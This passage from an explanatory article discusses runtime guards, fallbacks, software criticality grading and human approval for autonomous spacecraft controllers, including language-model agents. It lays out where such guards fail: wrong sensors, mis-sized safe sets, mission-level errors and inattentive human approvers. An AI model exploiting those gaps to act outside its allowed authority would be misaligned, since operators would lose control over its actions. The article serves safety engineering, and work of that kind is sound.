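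To recover, the controller has to infer the fault from the craft's unexpected response, and the craft may move the wrong way in the meantime. Shojaei's first guard had a latching safe hold, so once the guard took over, it kept control even if the controller would have recovered by itself.

Shojaei gave the controller a deadline based on how long recoveries normally take. The method, split-conformal prediction, uses results from separate calibration runs. Suppose an engineer records 99 successful recoveries and sets the deadline at the 95th shortest time. A new recovery of the same kind then has at least a 95% chance of meeting the deadline. If the craft has not recovered by the deadline, something is probably wrong and the guard should step in.

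With this deadline and a takeover rule that took the controller's adaptation into account, the learned controller stayed in charge 94.5% of the time, and the guard still caught the cases where it failed to recover. This result is also useful for language models, since an agent working through a fault may look wrong before it succeeds. But a deadline calibrated on one range of faults may be wrong for others. When Shojaei tested faults beyond the training range, a retrained controller recovered only 57% to 67% of the time. A statistical guarantee over many faults also doesn't ensure that the craft can survive until the deadline during any particular fault, so the guard still needs a separate limit on how far the craft may drift.

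### What a guard cannot check

If the sensors are wrong, the guard's prediction will be wrong too. In the braking example, suppose the range sensor reads 100 metres when the target is only 80 metres away. If the craft brakes from 3.2 m/s as the guard predicts, it will hit the target at about 1.4 m/s. Hitomi's fault protection failed for a similar reason. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guard that allows for errors in the agent's perception by restricting its actions further, which makes the craft more cautious. The method protects only against errors like those in the data used to design it.

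The guard also needs a safe set that matches the craft. In the satellite simulation with 1,000 runs, the designers looked for an action that guaranteed safety in each state of their model and found none for 20.4% of the states. A broken wheel can shrink the safe set. Engineers can save time during flight by computing the set in advance, but they must then assume worst-case conditions. Computing it on board takes more processing power but uses the craft's actual condition.

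*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) combines the two approaches in a guard for steering a vehicle along a path. The guard's calculation took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds in the worst case, about 150 times as long. Engineers have to design a guard around its slowest response, which in this case fits easily within the 50-millisecond control period.

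The fallback can fail too. Shojaei's PD controller, which would be a natural fallback, could not recover from a single reversed actuator, and Hitomi's safe mode broke the satellite apart. Designers also need to define "stop" for a spacecraft, since it keeps moving at its current speed after its thrusters are switched off. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore asks designers to report the safe set, the states in which the system can stop, the fallback's control authority, the longest allowable delay and the sensors on which the guard depends.

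Finally, a command can be safe and still be wrong for the mission. A guard that enforces only pointing and power limits will let an agent photograph the wrong continent. In Shojaei's simulation, software restricted the language model's output so that every plan had a valid format, but when instructions used unfamiliar wording, only 38% of the plans exactly matched the correct one. Further training on more varied wording raised this to 48%. Some of the other plans may have been harmless variations, but a guard that checks only the craft's physical safety would not distinguish them from serious mistakes.

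*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Its guard checks whether, after a command, a car could still reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. A spacecraft version could reject a manoeuvre that left too little propellant for the next one. People would still have to write down the mission's goals correctly, and there are far more possible mistakes in a mission than unsafe settings for a thruster.

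### Grading software by the harm it can cause

Space agencies demand different evidence for different software. The European space standards (ECSS) place software in four categories according to the worst consequences of its failure, from A for catastrophic consequences, such as loss of life, to D for minor ones. NASA classifies software by its purpose and reserves the strictest class for software on spacecraft that carry people. It decides separately whether software is safety-critical.

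Higher categories require more testing and independent review. For category A software, for example, the European standards require tests that exercise every statement and every decision in the code. Such tests reveal almost nothing about a language model, because the program that runs the model has relatively little code and the model's behaviour comes from billions of parameters that no engineer wrote.

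These rules favour putting the guard and the fallback in the highest category and the language model in a lower one. The European standards allow this in some cases, if a separate safeguard can prevent the harm and itself meets the stricter requirements. Engineers can then focus on a small program they can analyse. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) similarly describes the fallback as designed to give up performance for predictable behaviour.

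Other industries are taking a similar approach. According to *GURU*, aviation guidance places learned components within a development process that includes independent verification, and the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. *GURU* also notes that the established defence against common-cause failures in nuclear control software is to use different designs. A PD controller and a language model are very different designs, but they may still share a sensor, and a fault in it could affect both.

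A lower category is justified only for harm the guard can prevent. If a language model decides when to photograph a comet that will pass only once, a mistake could ruin the mission without exceeding any physical limit. The model would still need strict testing, or a person would have to approve the schedule.

### How much authority to grant

Bajwa's NASA paper *Leverage Points for Systems Health Management of Autonomous Systems* distinguishes a system's autonomy from its authority to sense, decide and act. A language model could diagnose a fault without help and still have no authority to switch off a heater. Experts disagree mainly about this authority.

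Martin Halliwell, an investor in space companies and former technology chief of the satellite operator SES, has argued for giving AI more control of spacecraft. His Space.com author page still lists his opinion piece, headlined "AI is ready to run spacecraft. Is the space industry ready for it?" The more cautious summary below it describes AI as "soon" able to help and leaves open whether the industry will allow it.

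Space.com published a heavily revised version, *How AI is changing spacecraft and satellite operations (op-ed)*, on 7 August 2026. In it, Halliwell writes that about 16,000 active satellites orbit the Earth and that as many as 70,000 more could launch within five years. A medium-sized constellation can face dozens of collision warnings a day, and waiting for a person to approve a response can take hours. But he writes that AI does not replace human oversight, since operators set the rules and can step in.

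His argument is strong for automation in general but weaker for language models. His best example of AI controlling a spacecraft is the Air Force's neural network, which does one narrow job. Collision avoidance suits conventional software, which can calculate the risk and choose a manoeuvre by a fixed rule. A staffed control room might manage 48 warnings a day, or one every half hour, although a fleet of thousands could not rely on people for every decision.

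*AI is not ready to fly solo in space* (Tremper, 2026) argues the opposite, that AI is not yet intelligent enough to handle the unknown and keep travellers safe. Camp (2026) summarises this argument in *Space tech*, saying that AI models struggle with unprecedented events and that human experts should make the final decisions. People also made the final decisions with SpaceHMchat and in the Perseverance drives.

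Human approval works well when correcting a mistake can wait, but it is slower when contact is intermittent. With the typical gap of nearly three hours, a fault that begins between contacts goes unseen on the ground for about 85 minutes on average. The operator then has ten minutes to understand the problem and approve a response, or the satellite must wait for the next contact. For a craft near Mars, a question and its answer take 8 to 48 minutes even with a perfect connection. *Architecting Autonomy for Safe Microgravity Free-Flyer Inspection* (Albee, Sternberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that heavy human involvement also limits the agility of small craft that inspect a space station, where contact is much easier.

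Approval also catches errors only if the person checks carefully, as Hitomi's thruster table showed. A person who approves hundreds of correct commands in a row may stop reading them closely, and larger fleets make this worse. *Autonomy On Orbit*, by Kratos, which sells satellite ground systems, suggests that operators supervise many largely self-managing satellites and intervene when something goes wrong. It recommends enough staff for the worst case, when the most satellites need attention at short notice. That could reduce the savings, because a solar storm or a faulty update can disturb a whole fleet at once.

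A guard can also check human commands, as Abate and colleagues showed with the joystick. Operators can use it to approve some actions in advance. They might let an agent that is out of contact restart an instrument or turn a satellite towards the Sun, but require a person's consent before it vents propellant or permanently disconnects a battery. Irreversible actions that cannot wait are harder to handle. Nobody on Earth could have approved anything during NEAR's 27 hours of silence, so a rule that required consent would have left every decision to the probe's existing fault protection.
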